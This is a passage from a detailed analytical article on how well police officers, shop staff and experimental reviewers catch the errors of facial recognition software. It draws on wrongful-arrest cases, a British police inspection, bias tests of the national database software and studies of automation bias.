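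False alerts have since fallen from 87.5 per cent of London alerts in 2020 to 0.56 per cent in 2025, the South East Londoner reports. Fussey and Murray's records suggest that raising the threshold alone could have a large effect. In the Soho and Romford trials, for which they list the scores, the nine people officers wrongly stopped all scored 0.60 or below. A threshold of 0.64 would have prevented all nine stops, but it would also have removed five of the eight correct matches. Scores from the older software may not carry over exactly to the current version, but most of the improvement probably came from the software and its settings rather than from officers' checks.

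A higher threshold also changes which errors remain. Several of the alerts that officers rejected in 2018 and 2019 were easy to reject because the two pictures showed people of different sexes or ethnicities. Such pairs should seldom score 0.64. The remaining false alerts are more likely to involve close lookalikes, who are harder for both people and software to tell apart. This could be one reason officers went on to stop six of the ten people in the latest London figures, though ten cases are too few to be sure. Experiments on how well reviewers compare faces give a better measure.

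### Mr Thompson's stop

The police stopped Shaun Thompson while looking for his brother, who closely resembles him. Holgate and Farbey say the stop took place near London Bridge station on 23 February 2024. The brother was on the watchlist because a court had issued a warrant against him for breaching bail, after an allegation that he had caused grievous bodily harm to Thompson himself.

The officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the list, but they questioned him and made him prove his identity. When he declined to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. Thompson showed them a picture of his passport on his phone. They let him go after considering what the Police National Computer held about his brother. The stop lasted almost 30 minutes, according to Computer Weekly. The Met later agreed to pay Thompson a settlement when he withdrew his challenge to the policy then in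 force.

This case is troubling because the officers looked at Thompson and suspected that the machine was wrong, but continued the stop and demanded that he settle the question for them. A test that only measured whether reviewers notice errors would count their doubt as a success. The sociologists Pete Fussey, Bethan Davies and Martin Innes, whose 2021 paper Computer Weekly quotes, offer one explanation: an officer who acts on an alert is interpreting a suggestion from the computer, so the suspicion exists before the officer has used any judgement.

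Police forces see a short stop as part of checking an alert. In the 2018 and 2019 trials, officers had a script for asking people their names in order to "verify your identity and the accuracy of the alert". Western Australia's police say their officers engaged with people to verify the alert before taking appropriate action. After winning in the High Court, the Metropolitan Police said in *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* that trained officers assess alerts on the ground and decide what action, if any, is needed. The force also says it has never arrested anyone as a result of a false alert.

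This reply has considerable merit. Comparing two photographs can't reliably tell brothers apart, however long someone looks, while a name and a document may do so in a minute. Six mistakes in a year, each leading to a short conversation, is also a small number among more than three million faces scanned. But a stop burdens the person stopped, and if the conversation is the check, the machine's result has already affected someone before anyone has confirmed it. The burden also depends on the person. Someone with a passport on their phone may be on their way quickly, while someone who has no documents, or who knows that they need not answer and says so, may not. It would be fairer to count every stop of the wrong person as an error, however politely it ends.

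### Shops

Shops use similar software, but guards and supermarket staff act on the alerts. They lack the powers police officers have to establish who someone is, but they can tell a customer, in front of neighbours, to leave the shop.

In the most careful shop trial so far, the New Zealand supermarket company Foodstuffs North Island ran live face recognition in 25 stores for six months in 2024. It was looking for people who had previously been violent or seriously misbehaved there. Two trained staff had to confirm a match before anyone acted on it. The Privacy Commissioner, who monitored the trial and reported on it in June 2025, counted 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208.

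That means staff did not confirm 31 per cent of alerts. Some of those 534 alerts may have been correct, since a cautious reviewer may reject a correct match, but the figure suggests that staff were making real decisions. The Commissioner concluded that the trial, whose safeguards included requiring two people to agree, complied with New Zealand's privacy law. Even so, a store in Rotorua wrongly identified a Māori woman, Te Ani Solomon, as someone it had banned, and staff told her to leave although she offered identification. The company called it human error. As in Thompson's stop, human review helps only if the people doing it are willing to consider evidence that emerges after the match.

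Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, shows what happens without such a check. In December 2023, the US consumer protection regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), filed a complaint over the company's use of face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. The FTC said the company built a database of tens of thousands of people it suspected of wrongdoing, often using poor-quality images such as CCTV stills and employees' phone pictures. The system sent alerts to staff, who followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police. In one case, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

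The FTC's complaint against Rite Aid describes failures at almost every point where a person could have stepped in. It alleges that the company did not test the system's accuracy before using it, enforce standards for the images, or properly train staff to expect false matches. According to the complaint, Rite Aid later adopted a system that let employees report bad matches, and required them to do so, but did not make sure that they did. One person's database entry set off more than 900 alerts in five days at over 130 stores across the country. Anyone looking at the totals would have seen that the alerts could not all be for one shoplifter, but an employee with a single alert in one store had no way to tell. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had used the technology in a limited number of stores. It accepted a settlement that bars it from using face recognition for surveillance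 for five years.

The main supplier to shops in Britain is Facewatch, which runs a shared watchlist. A retailer submits a report and an image of someone it suspects of theft or violence, and other subscribing shops nearby may receive an alert when that person walks in. Facewatch says trained people review matches before an alert goes out, and it advertises an accuracy of 99.98 per cent. A shopper can't tell from that figure how often alerts are wrong without knowing what it is a percentage of.

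Two recent British cases involved errors that no such percentage would cover. In May and June 2025, staff at two Home Bargains shops in Greater Manchester made Danielle Horan leave. The system had recognised her correctly, but the watchlist wrongly recorded her as having stolen about £10 worth of toilet rolls, which she had paid for. A reviewer who compared her face with the photograph would have correctly confirmed the match. To catch the error, someone would have had to check the accusation before it went on the list.

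In the other case, early in 2026, staff at a Sainsbury's supermarket in south London told Warren Rajah to leave after an alert about a different customer. Rajah was not on the watchlist. Sainsbury's apologised and said that the technology was not at fault, because staff had approached the wrong person. The alert and any review of it may both have been correct, but the check failed when staff matched the picture on the screen to a customer in the shop. To confirm that he was not on the list, Rajah had to send Facewatch a photograph of himself and a copy of his passport.

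## Checking the results of police face searches

When a street camera raises an alert, the person is still nearby, and an officer can usually check the match by asking for their name. A detective with a still from a shop's CCTV has nobody to ask and relies on the search for a name. If the search gives the wrong name, the person it belongs to may not find out until officers arrive at their door, sometimes months later and hundreds of miles from the crime. Police have far more time to check these results than they do in the street, and a mistake can do the person far more harm.

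### A list of lookalikes

British police run most of their face searches on the Police National Database, which pools records from forces across the UK and includes about 19 million photographs of people in custody. *Summary* (2025), published by the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, describes the procedure. A trained operator submits an image and looks through the faces the software returns. If one seems to match, the operator passes it to the investigating officer, who compares the pictures again and must look for other evidence before acting. Officially, the result is intelligence, which can start an inquiry but can't prove who somebody is.

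The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the software behind the national database, describes two settings that shape the candidate list: the number of faces to return and an optional similarity threshold. Without a threshold, the software always returns the closest faces it has. If the police have never photographed the culprit, every face on the list, including the top-ranked one, belongs to somebody else.

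A threshold can shorten or empty the list, but it is less effective at excluding false matches in a database this large. Even at a false match rate of 1 in 10 million, which is strict enough for a street watchlist of 1,000 names, a search of 19 million photographs would produce about two false matches on average. The chance of at least one would be 85 per cent if the comparisons were independent.

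When an operator checks the candidates from a face search, the correct answer is often "none of these". The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports that 81 of 4,006 searches in Scotland, about 2 per cent, led to a match, a lead or a verification.

The faces that an operator has to reject are also unusually hard to reject, because the software ranks people by how much they resemble the culprit. The highest-ranked wrong candidate is therefore the closest lookalike in the database. Adding more people improves the chance that the database includes the culprit, but also the chance that it includes a closer lookalike. The software is very accurate in good conditions. In the laboratory's test, with sharp photographs and the right person always in the database, it ranked that person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. An operator who has seen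 many such successes has good reason to trust the first face on the list, but that face is always the wrong person when the culprit isn't in the database.

### Why a line-up repeats the mistake

Investigators often try to corroborate a match by showing a witness a line-up, usually six photographs, one of the suspect and five "fillers" of people known to be innocent. If the witness picks the suspect, the police seem to have two pieces of evidence, the software's match and the witness's memory.

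The *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which the American Civil Liberties Union filed in a Florida lawsuit, explains why a witness who picks the suspect from a lineup may not independently confirm a face-search match. The software chose the suspect because he looks like the culprit. The police then chose the fillers, the other people in the lineup, because they look like the suspect, so the fillers tend to resemble the culprit less than the suspect does. An honest witness with a fairly good memory of the culprit will therefore be drawn to the suspect, even if he is only a lookalike.

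The strength of a witness's line-up pick as evidence depends on how much more often witnesses pick guilty suspects than innocent ones. Suppose they pick the culprit 60 per cent of the time when he is in the line-up. An innocent man suspected because his van was parked nearby need not look like the culprit, and witnesses might pick him 5 per cent of the time. A pick is then 60/5 = 12 times as likely if the suspect is guilty. If the police suspect an innocent man because software chose his face out of millions for its resemblance to the culprit's, witnesses might pick him 40 per cent of the time, and the ratio falls to 60/40 = 1.5. If guilt and innocence were equally likely before the line-up, a pick would raise the probability of guilt to 92 per cent in the first case but only 60 per cent in the second.

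Those percentages are invented, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on them. A second witness also adds less than one would hope. Even if the witnesses never speak to each other, two picks multiply the odds by only 2.25 for the lookalike, compared with 144 for the man with the van.

A line-up can still be useful after a face search, because the police learn something if the witness says "none of them". The police could also take the fillers from the search's candidate list, so that the witness sees several lookalikes. But they can't reasonably count the witness's choice as independent proof. Detroit and Indiana forbid arrests based only on a search result and a line-up.

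The ACLU counts at least 15 people whom US police have wrongly arrested after a false face search match. In more than half of these cases, a witness picked the wrong person from a photo line-up. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reported at least nine wrongful arrests in March 2026. Both counts are minimums because cases can take years to surface, and one arrest from June 2021 became public only in April 2026. Neither count gives an error rate, because nobody has a reliable figure for how many searches led to a correct arrest.

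### Three arrests from Jacksonville searches

The Florida lawsuit concerns Robert Dillon, a commercial crab fisherman from Fort Myers. The following account comes mostly from his lawyers, who are arguing his side.

Late on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach tried to persuade a girl under twelve to leave with him. The next day a police officer used a phone to photograph the CCTV footage on a computer screen. The man's face was small, turned to one side and partly in shadow. The lead investigator sent pictures to neighbouring agencies, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a search. The investigator noted the result as a "93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The lawyers believe that the sergeant didn't say how many other faces the software had returned or how they had scored, and they found no sign that the investigator asked.

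The investigator called Dillon the same afternoon. Dillon said that he lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away, had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. Dillon recalled the investigator replying that he was convinced Dillon was the man. In January 2024 another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who had been busy during the incident and had not heard everything the man said. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100 per cent sure. The police never showed the girl photographs.

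The case file shows no activity for the next six months. At the end of July the investigator applied for a warrant, a judge signed it on 1 August, and a deputy arrested Dillon at home in front of his wife. He spent the night in jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges months later.

The search produced a wrong candidate, as searches often do. Human control failed at the next step, when the investigator had the information to reject the candidate but didn't use it. The manager had described the culprit as a regular customer, which is very unlikely to be true of a man who lives 300 miles away. A check of number-plate cameras had also found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the days around the incident. This was weaker evidence against the match, since he could have travelled in someone else's car. The culprit also seems to have ordered through the restaurant's app or website, so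 its records might have identified him without comparing faces. The lawyers believe nobody asked for those records.

The judge was the last person who could have stopped the arrest. According to the lawyers, the application left out the regular customer, the plate check, the telephone call and the poor quality of the image. It presented the manager's identification of the man and the sergeant's face recognition match as though they were two separate findings.

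Police accounts also tend to blame officers' failure to investigate search results. T.K. Waters, the Jacksonville sheriff, said of the Dillon case that he would probably kick out of his office anyone who offered a face recognition hit as grounds for arrest, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*. The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, which runs Florida's shared face database, holds that its results are never "matches" and that failures to investigate are "a people problem", according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. Jacksonville Beach had a written rule telling officers to make their own identity determination and to treat results strictly as leads, but by the lawyers' account it didn't say what they had to do to confirm or exclude one.

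Jalil Richardson's case is a harder test of the police position because the sheriff's office can point to more evidence. In April 2025 a man bought a car from a stranger in a Jacksonville car park and then learned that it was stolen. A deputy ran a face search using images of the seller from surveillance video and a fake Georgia identity card. The software returned Richardson with a score of 85 per cent, according to WSOC-TV's *AI misidentification results in wrongful arrest; man seeks justice*. Richardson lived in Charlotte, North Carolina, about 400 miles away. He spent 33 days in jail there and another 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. By then he had lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

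The sheriff's office told Action News Jax, a local television station, that the buyer and the buyer's brother had separately picked Richardson from a line-up. Each had spent about 30 minutes with the seller. A judge also found sufficient grounds for the arrest. The office says it is wrong to assume that face recognition decided the matter.

Two people who spent half an hour with a man are much better witnesses than a busy restaurant manager, and a detective who had never heard of lookalikes would have found them convincing. But both chose from line-ups built around the same face, so the second pick did little to test the first. Time cards could have tested it, because they showed that Richardson was at work when the seller was in Jacksonville. Richardson says nobody contacted him to find out where he had been.

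The same statement wrongly describes the similarity score as "a probability rating of how similar the patterns are". An investigator who reads a score of 85 per cent as an 85 per cent chance of guilt will see little need to check with an employer.

In a third Jacksonville case, the software apparently found the right face. A sex offender had taken two photographs from another man's Facebook page and sent them to an undercover officer who was posing as a 13-year-old girl. The search led to the man in the photographs, a supermarket assistant manager and father of two, and the police arrested him. Any number of reviewers could have correctly agreed that the photographs showed him. The mistake was to assume that he had sent them. Because the offence took place online, even asking whether he had been in Jacksonville might not have cleared him, and somebody had to ask who controlled the account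 that sent the photographs.

### What inspectors found in Britain

Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, 26, at home in Southampton for a burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away. Thames Valley Police's software had matched him to CCTV footage from the scene. He says he has never visited the city, according to the New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026). Big Brother Watch says the police held him for nine hours. If the force followed the national routine, an operator and an investigating officer had each compared the pictures and accepted the match. The routine then called for other evidence, such as something placing Choudhury in Milton Keynes, but any such evidence would have been unsound if he was never there.

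The police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, has since examined how dependable that routine is. It visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April 2026 and reported in November. In its summary, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, the inspectorate accepts that face search can be a valuable and proportionate tool. But inspectors found that some less experienced investigators didn't always understand that they had to corroborate a potential match through further enquiries.

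According to the report, as quoted in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, some investigators did not know that search results were intelligence rather than evidence. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the software and took inappropriate action. Experienced investigators generally understood the limits. But less experienced investigators are more likely to ask for a search, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*.

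Police in the UK now make more than 300,000 search requests a year. Two forces made over 25,000 in the year to March 2026, while several made fewer than 1,000. Forces generally couldn't show that the searches had improved their performance. Figures on unidentified suspects in London allow a rough comparison between software and people. Mike Neville, a former Met detective who set up a unit of officers with exceptional memories for faces, obtained them for the year to March 2025. Software made 2,126 of the Met's 10,431 identifications, and people made the rest. People also misidentify suspects, so the figures don't show which method is more accurate, but they do suggest that a force that doubts a search result has other ways to identify the suspect.

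The Home Office published a survey alongside the inspection, with replies from 779 users of the national database, or 13 per cent of those eligible. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year. A match does not meet the legal standard for evidence of identification, but about a third thought it did or were unsure. Those who replied may be keener than their colleagues, so the real position could be worse. The survey covered users of the database, and the investigators who receive the results often have less training.

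Each force is supposed to audit 1 per cent of its searches, which at present volumes would mean about 3,000 a year nationally. Returns to the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, show how that went:

| Result | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number | 2 |
| Audited more than the required number | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor who could not access the database | 2 |
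| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |

The headline that only two of the 43 territorial forces in England and Wales audited the correct number of searches is slightly unfair, since ten audited more than they had to. But the other 31 could not show that they had met a very modest minimum. If a search is not audited, nobody will notice a poor image or a missing reason unless the case goes wrong in public.

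Inspectors also found that the searchable database included custody photographs the police should already have deleted. Comparing faces carefully does not correct this, because the people in those photographs should not have been candidates.

The inspectorate made 16 recommendations. It wants every force to have a policy by mid-2027, and wants the College of Policing to review training and add guidance on face search to the national courses for investigators. By the end of 2027 it wants agreed data on what searches achieve, and a national system with mandatory training. It also calls for independent oversight of all police face recognition, and asks the Home Office to consider new legislation and to require a statutory code of practice. Amanda Blakeman, the chief constable who leads on the database, replied that work was already under way and that results are "investigative leads, not evidence".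 Officers have had that principle for years, but inexperienced investigators may never have been told it, so the recommendations on training and supervision matter more than restating it.

### The bias in the national software

The Police National Database uses version 5.5 of face-search software from Cognitec, a German company. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software on volunteers from its earlier study of the Met's cameras, using a database of about 180,000 photographs divided equally between Asian, Black and white people. It ran 3,513 searches in which the volunteer was in the database and 3,914 in which the volunteer was not. In the second group, any face that scored above the threshold was a false candidate. The table gives the share of searches that found the right person, followed by the share that produced at least one false candidate.

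| Threshold | Right person found | False candidate, all searches | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate was 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.4 per cent for Black men. The Home Office says that at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches. In the table, it does so only at thresholds of about 0.80 and below, where the groups differ clearly.

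The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the test one. If each extra comparison carried the same independent risk, an overall false-candidate rate of 0.2 per cent would grow to about 19 per cent, and one of 2.7 per cent to about 94 per cent. This calculation overstates the growth because false matches cluster on certain faces, and the rate also depends on the mix of people in the database. Even so, the low percentages in the table are not good evidence that false candidates are rare in searches of 19 million photographs.

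The bias harms people in the database who resemble the person in the CCTV still, while that person benefits if suspicion falls on somebody else. Most false candidates belong to the same demographic group as the face in the search, and the laboratory found that who the police search for can affect the balance of candidates more than the algorithm does. It reweighted its searches to match the people police arrest. Without a threshold, Black women made up 4 per cent of top-ranked false candidates and white men 47 per cent. With a threshold of 0.70, the shares were 9 and 29 per cent. The threshold reduced false candidates for everyone, but much less for some groups than for others.

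In November 2024 the National Police Chiefs' Council told chief constables that it had raised the threshold. Both false candidates and successful matches fell. Later that month, after feedback from forces, the council lowered the threshold again. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only about a year later, in the week before the test results came out. It called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

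With the lower threshold back in place, protection from the bias depended on human checks. The Home Office says policing is confident that its training, processes and operational practices protect the public, because a trained user and an investigating officer must both look at every potential match. The laboratory didn't test this and said that correction by operators was outside its scope.

Even good operators would not remove the bias if they rejected wrong candidates from every group at the same rate. Suppose they reject nine in ten. At a threshold of 0.80, the rate in the table would fall from 5.5 to 0.55 per cent for Black people and from 0.04 to 0.004 per cent for white people. Far fewer innocent people would come under suspicion, but the ratio between the groups would not change. (The ratio is very uncertain, because the standard error of the white figure is as large as the figure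 itself.) To remove the bias, operators would have to be much better at rejecting wrong candidates who are Black than those who are white. Nothing in the published routine would make them so, and experiments on how people compare faces give little reason to expect it.

The inspectors could not be certain whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest. Elected police and crime commissioners had already said there was no evidence of harm, but that this seemed "more by luck than design", as quoted in Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. Most forces could not show adequate audits, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence that the check works.

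Even an unbiased algorithm will return lookalikes, though better software seems a surer remedy for bias than reminding operators to be careful. Cognitec says later versions of its software have significantly reduced the bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has instead bought an algorithm from a rival, Idemia, which independent testers found could run at settings with no significant difference between groups. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the Home Office plans to make this algorithm available to police in 2027.

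### Searching from a phone

Some British police officers can now use a phone to photograph someone they have stopped and search a police database for a match, which police call operator-initiated facial recognition. *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* (Wilding and Dathan, 2026) found that South Wales and Gwent officers already had it, Merseyside Police had tried it on 125 officers' phones in one area, and the Met planned a test. Officers typically use it when someone refuses to give a name, seems to have given a false one, or is unconscious. West Midlands Police have begun searching with images from body-worn cameras. The Home Office says it has no plans for a national scheme, although the national matching service it is building could support one.

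An officer in the street has some advantages over an operator at a desk. The photograph the officer takes is much better than a CCTV still. In the Cognitec test, 1,133 of 1,135 searches with smartphone pictures of this kind put the right person first. The officer can also compare the candidate image with the face of the person present, ask questions and look at documents. A correct result may also spare someone a trip to the police station.

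But no second reviewer checks a handheld search. The officer who was suspicious enough to search also decides whether the result is right, with the person standing there. A mistake in a CCTV search harms a stranger in the database, whereas a mistake in a handheld search harms the person in front of the officer, who may have somebody else's criminal record attributed to them. If a force used software like Cognitec's at a low threshold, people from the groups with the highest rates in the table would be most at risk.

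Much therefore depends on when officers may search and what else they must consider. Merseyside Police officers may search only after exhausting other reasonable methods of identification, such as checking documents. The data protection regulator, the ICO (2025), gave the South Wales and Gwent forces a high level of assurance, but it reviewed their governance and did not test the technology.

The documented limits on Mobile Fortify, an app used by US immigration agents, are looser. The news site 404 Media reported in 2025 that agents were using it to photograph people in the street and look up their identity and immigration status in government records. It also published an internal government document under which people could not decline the scan. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told the site that Immigration and Customs Enforcement officials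 had said they treated an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. By his account, they also said an officer could disregard proof of citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app indicated that the person was not a citizen.

This is an opposition politician's report of what officials said, not a written rule, and it doesn't establish how agents behave. Officers arguably shouldn't treat papers as conclusive either, since people can forge or borrow them, and a birth certificate has no photograph. But if the account is accurate, the practice it describes reverses the order that Merseyside requires. The officer searches first, and documents that could expose a false match no longer count as evidence against it.

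404 Media reported in January 2026 on testimony about a woman whom agents had detained in Oregon. The agents scanned her face twice, and the app returned two different names, both wrong. An agent who accepted either result as definitive would have misidentified her.

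## How well people catch the errors of face recognition

Police records contain little information about how well people reject false matches. In an experiment, researchers know who is in every photograph, so they can show participants pairs of faces that software has wrongly matched and count how many the participants accept.

### A test with 801 reviewers

Edakoth and colleagues reported such a test in 2026, funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. They took passport-style photographs of about 2,100 people and ran them through four commercial face algorithms, labelled A to D. All four missed at most about 1 per cent of true matches at every threshold in the study.

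For each algorithm, the researchers calculated the score thresholds that give false match rates of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. These four thresholds define three bands. A false match in the loosest band passes the 1 in 1,000 threshold but not the 1 in 10,000 one. A false match in the strictest band passes the 1 in 100,000 threshold but not the 1 in a million one.

After excluding twins, the researchers took three pairs of different people from each band, almost always the three with the highest scores. They added the three lowest-scoring true matches above the strictest band. The 801 reviewers had no training for the task. Each rated the 12 pairs for one algorithm on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. They had no time limit, and most finished within ten minutes. They saw no score or verdict from the software.

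Untrained reviewers accepted about 8.5 per cent of the false matches in the loosest band and 21 per cent in the strictest, where errors were hardest to catch. The paper's other figures imply about 10 per cent for the middle band. Reviewers caught more errors than the more pessimistic writing on human oversight would suggest, but they also rejected 33 per cent of the true matches.

Reviewers could do better or worse than this in live use. The researchers chose the most confusable pairs in each band, so people should do better on an average false match. But the photographs were sharp, evenly lit and taken from the front, and street cameras seldom produce such images. Three-quarters of the pairs showed different people, which may have biased reviewers towards answering "different", and the researchers also counted "not sure" as "different". Both choices make reviewers look better at rejecting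 false matches and worse at accepting true ones.

### Sensitivity and response bias

A reviewer who answered "different" every time would catch every false match but also reject every true one. Psychologists therefore measure sensitivity, the ability to tell true matches from false ones, separately from response bias, the tendency to favour one answer whatever the pictures show. They usually do this with signal detection theory, which assumes that each pair of pictures gives the reviewer some impression of likeness, and that the reviewer answers "same" when that impression is stronger than a personal cut-off.

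Let *H* be the share of true matches a reviewer accepts and *F* the share of false matches. Let *z* convert each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so that *z*(0.5) is zero. Then

sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

bias *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A reviewer who guesses has a *d′* of zero, and a positive *c* means that the reviewer leans towards answering "different". In the loosest band *H* is 0.67 and *F* is 0.085, so *z*(*H*) is about 0.44 and *z*(*F*) is about −1.37, which gives a *d′* of 1.81 and a *c* of about 0.46. In the strictest band *d′* falls to 1.24 and *c* to 0.18. People have a *d′* between 1.64 and 1.75 on the short versions of a standard face-matching test that experts helped to assemble, so the lookalikes that software picks out at a strict setting are harder to tell apart than the pairs in that test.

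Edakoth and colleagues also conclude that reviewers were less inclined to answer "different" in the strictest band, but that seems to be an artefact. Reviewers saw the pairs in random order and couldn't tell which band a pair came from, so they could hardly have used a separate cut-off for each band. All three bands use the same true matches, so *H* is fixed, and when only *F* changes, *c* has to fall by half as much as *d′*. Here *c* falls by 0.28 and *d′* by 0.57. The loss of sensitivity is real and is enough to explain the result.

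### Fewer errors, each harder to catch

The following calculation shows that strict thresholds do not undermine human checking and that looser ones would not be safer. In a million comparisons between different people, software with a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 reports 1,000 false matches. Of these, 900 fall in the loosest band, 90 in the middle band, 9 in the strictest and 1 beyond it. Applying the reviewers' acceptance rates to each group, and treating the last one like the strictest band, gives the first row of this table. The other rows leave out the bands that a stricter threshold removes.

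| False match rate at the threshold | False matches from the software | Left after one review | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | About 88 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | About 11 | 11% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | About 2 | 21% |

About two errors remain after review at the strictest setting, compared with 88 at the loosest, even though the reviewer's failure rate has more than doubled. The reviewer removes about eight errors at the strictest setting, compared with more than 900 at the loosest. An organisation that has tightened its threshold should be pleased with the result, but it can no longer describe the reviewer as the main safeguard.

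London's street cameras raise false alerts at a far lower rate than any tested in this experiment. They raised ten in the year to September 2025 from some 49 billion comparisons (about 3.1 million faces against lists of roughly 15,500 names), or about one in 5 billion. The strictest band in the experiment stops at one in a million. Edakoth and colleagues could not find enough false matches beyond that point to test, and they expect people to do worse there. London officers stopped six of the ten people wrongly flagged, which loosely fits that expectation, though the force's policy also encourages stops.

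### Two equally accurate algorithms can be unequally easy to check

Reviewers found some algorithms' mistakes easier to spot than others'. These are the shares of false matches they accepted, worked back from the published values of *d′* and *c*:

| Algorithm | Loosest band | Middle band | Strictest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| B | 7% | 11% | 24% |
| C | 11% | 11% | 29% |
| D | 10% | 10% | 17% |

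In the strictest band, reviewers accepted significantly fewer of the false matches from A and D than from B and C. The middle band showed no significant differences. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that some algorithms may rely on much the same features as people do, so reviewers mistake the same pairs for matches. They want buyers to test for this before choosing a product, and note that current biometric testing standards don't cover it.

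The idea is sensible, but the evidence is thin because each percentage in the table rests on just three pairs of faces. If reviewers accepted two of algorithm C's pairs 14 per cent of the time and the third, an unusually similar pair, 60 per cent of the time, that one pair would raise the average from 14 to 29 per cent. About 200 people rated each set, so the figures are precise for those particular faces, but they are little help in predicting whether people would catch the algorithm's next false match.

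Edakoth and colleagues report that a 2024 study by Clothier and colleagues found that newer algorithms can make face comparison harder for human reviewers. Better software makes fewer of the obvious mistakes that people caught easily, such as confusing a man with a woman.

### What the software's verdict does to a reviewer

Reviewers in the 2026 test judged each pair of faces without help, but real reviewers almost never do, because an alert means the system has already judged the faces a likely match. Researchers have known for decades, notably from aviation, that people tend to rely on automated advice. This tendency, called automation bias, is the only psychological bias that the EU's AI Act names, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out.

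The early face experiments used invented advice. In 2018 Fysh and Bindemann showed people pairs of faces with an on-screen label that was right for 60 per cent of pairs, wrong for 20 per cent and "unresolved" for the rest. People followed the labels even when told to ignore them. Fysh and Bindemann thought the labels might be drawing attention away from the faces.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested that explanation on 376 paid volunteers in Maryland. Each rated 12 pairs of faces on paper. One group saw the pairs alone. The other two groups saw a label on every pair, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed to a computer in one group and to a human in the other. Half the volunteers in each labelled group saw a given pair with one label and half with the opposite label, so the labels carried no information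 at all. After excluding 33 people who misjudged two easy pairs of celebrities, the researchers found this:

| Label | False matches accepted | True matches accepted | Sensitivity *d′* | Bias *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The label moved people's cut-off and had no clear effect on their sensitivity. They seem to have looked at the faces as carefully as before and then demanded less likeness before answering "same". This matters for anyone trying to prevent the problem, because telling operators to concentrate won't help if they already are concentrating. (A small loss of sensitivity could have escaped notice, since the estimates are not very precise.)

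The labels also swayed volunteers equally whether they supposedly came from a person or a computer, even though more volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify faces (18 per cent) than a computer's (8 per cent). A reviewer who can see that a colleague has already said "match" would therefore be swayed about as much as one who can see the machine's answer.

Later researchers gave people advice that was usually right, which is closer to real use. Daniel Carragher and Peter Hancock published five experiments in 2023 in which people matched faces with the help of a simulated system that was more than 90 per cent accurate. Most people improved, but on average they scored well below what they would have scored by accepting every verdict. They missed the system's errors and overturned many of its correct answers, even though they knew exactly how accurate it was. Carragher, Sturman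 and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, found the same average shortfall, but also a fairly skilled minority who did better with the system than they or the system could do alone.

People rely more on face recognition software when faces are covered. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that the software's decisions shifted people's ratings further when the faces were masked. People look for help when a comparison is hard, but the pairs that are hard for people are often hard for the software too.

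### Less time, and few errors to find

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) measured the effect of time pressure in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. They showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces, each for two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw the verdict of a simulated system that they knew was right 92.3 per cent of the time, and then gave a final answer without seeing the faces again.

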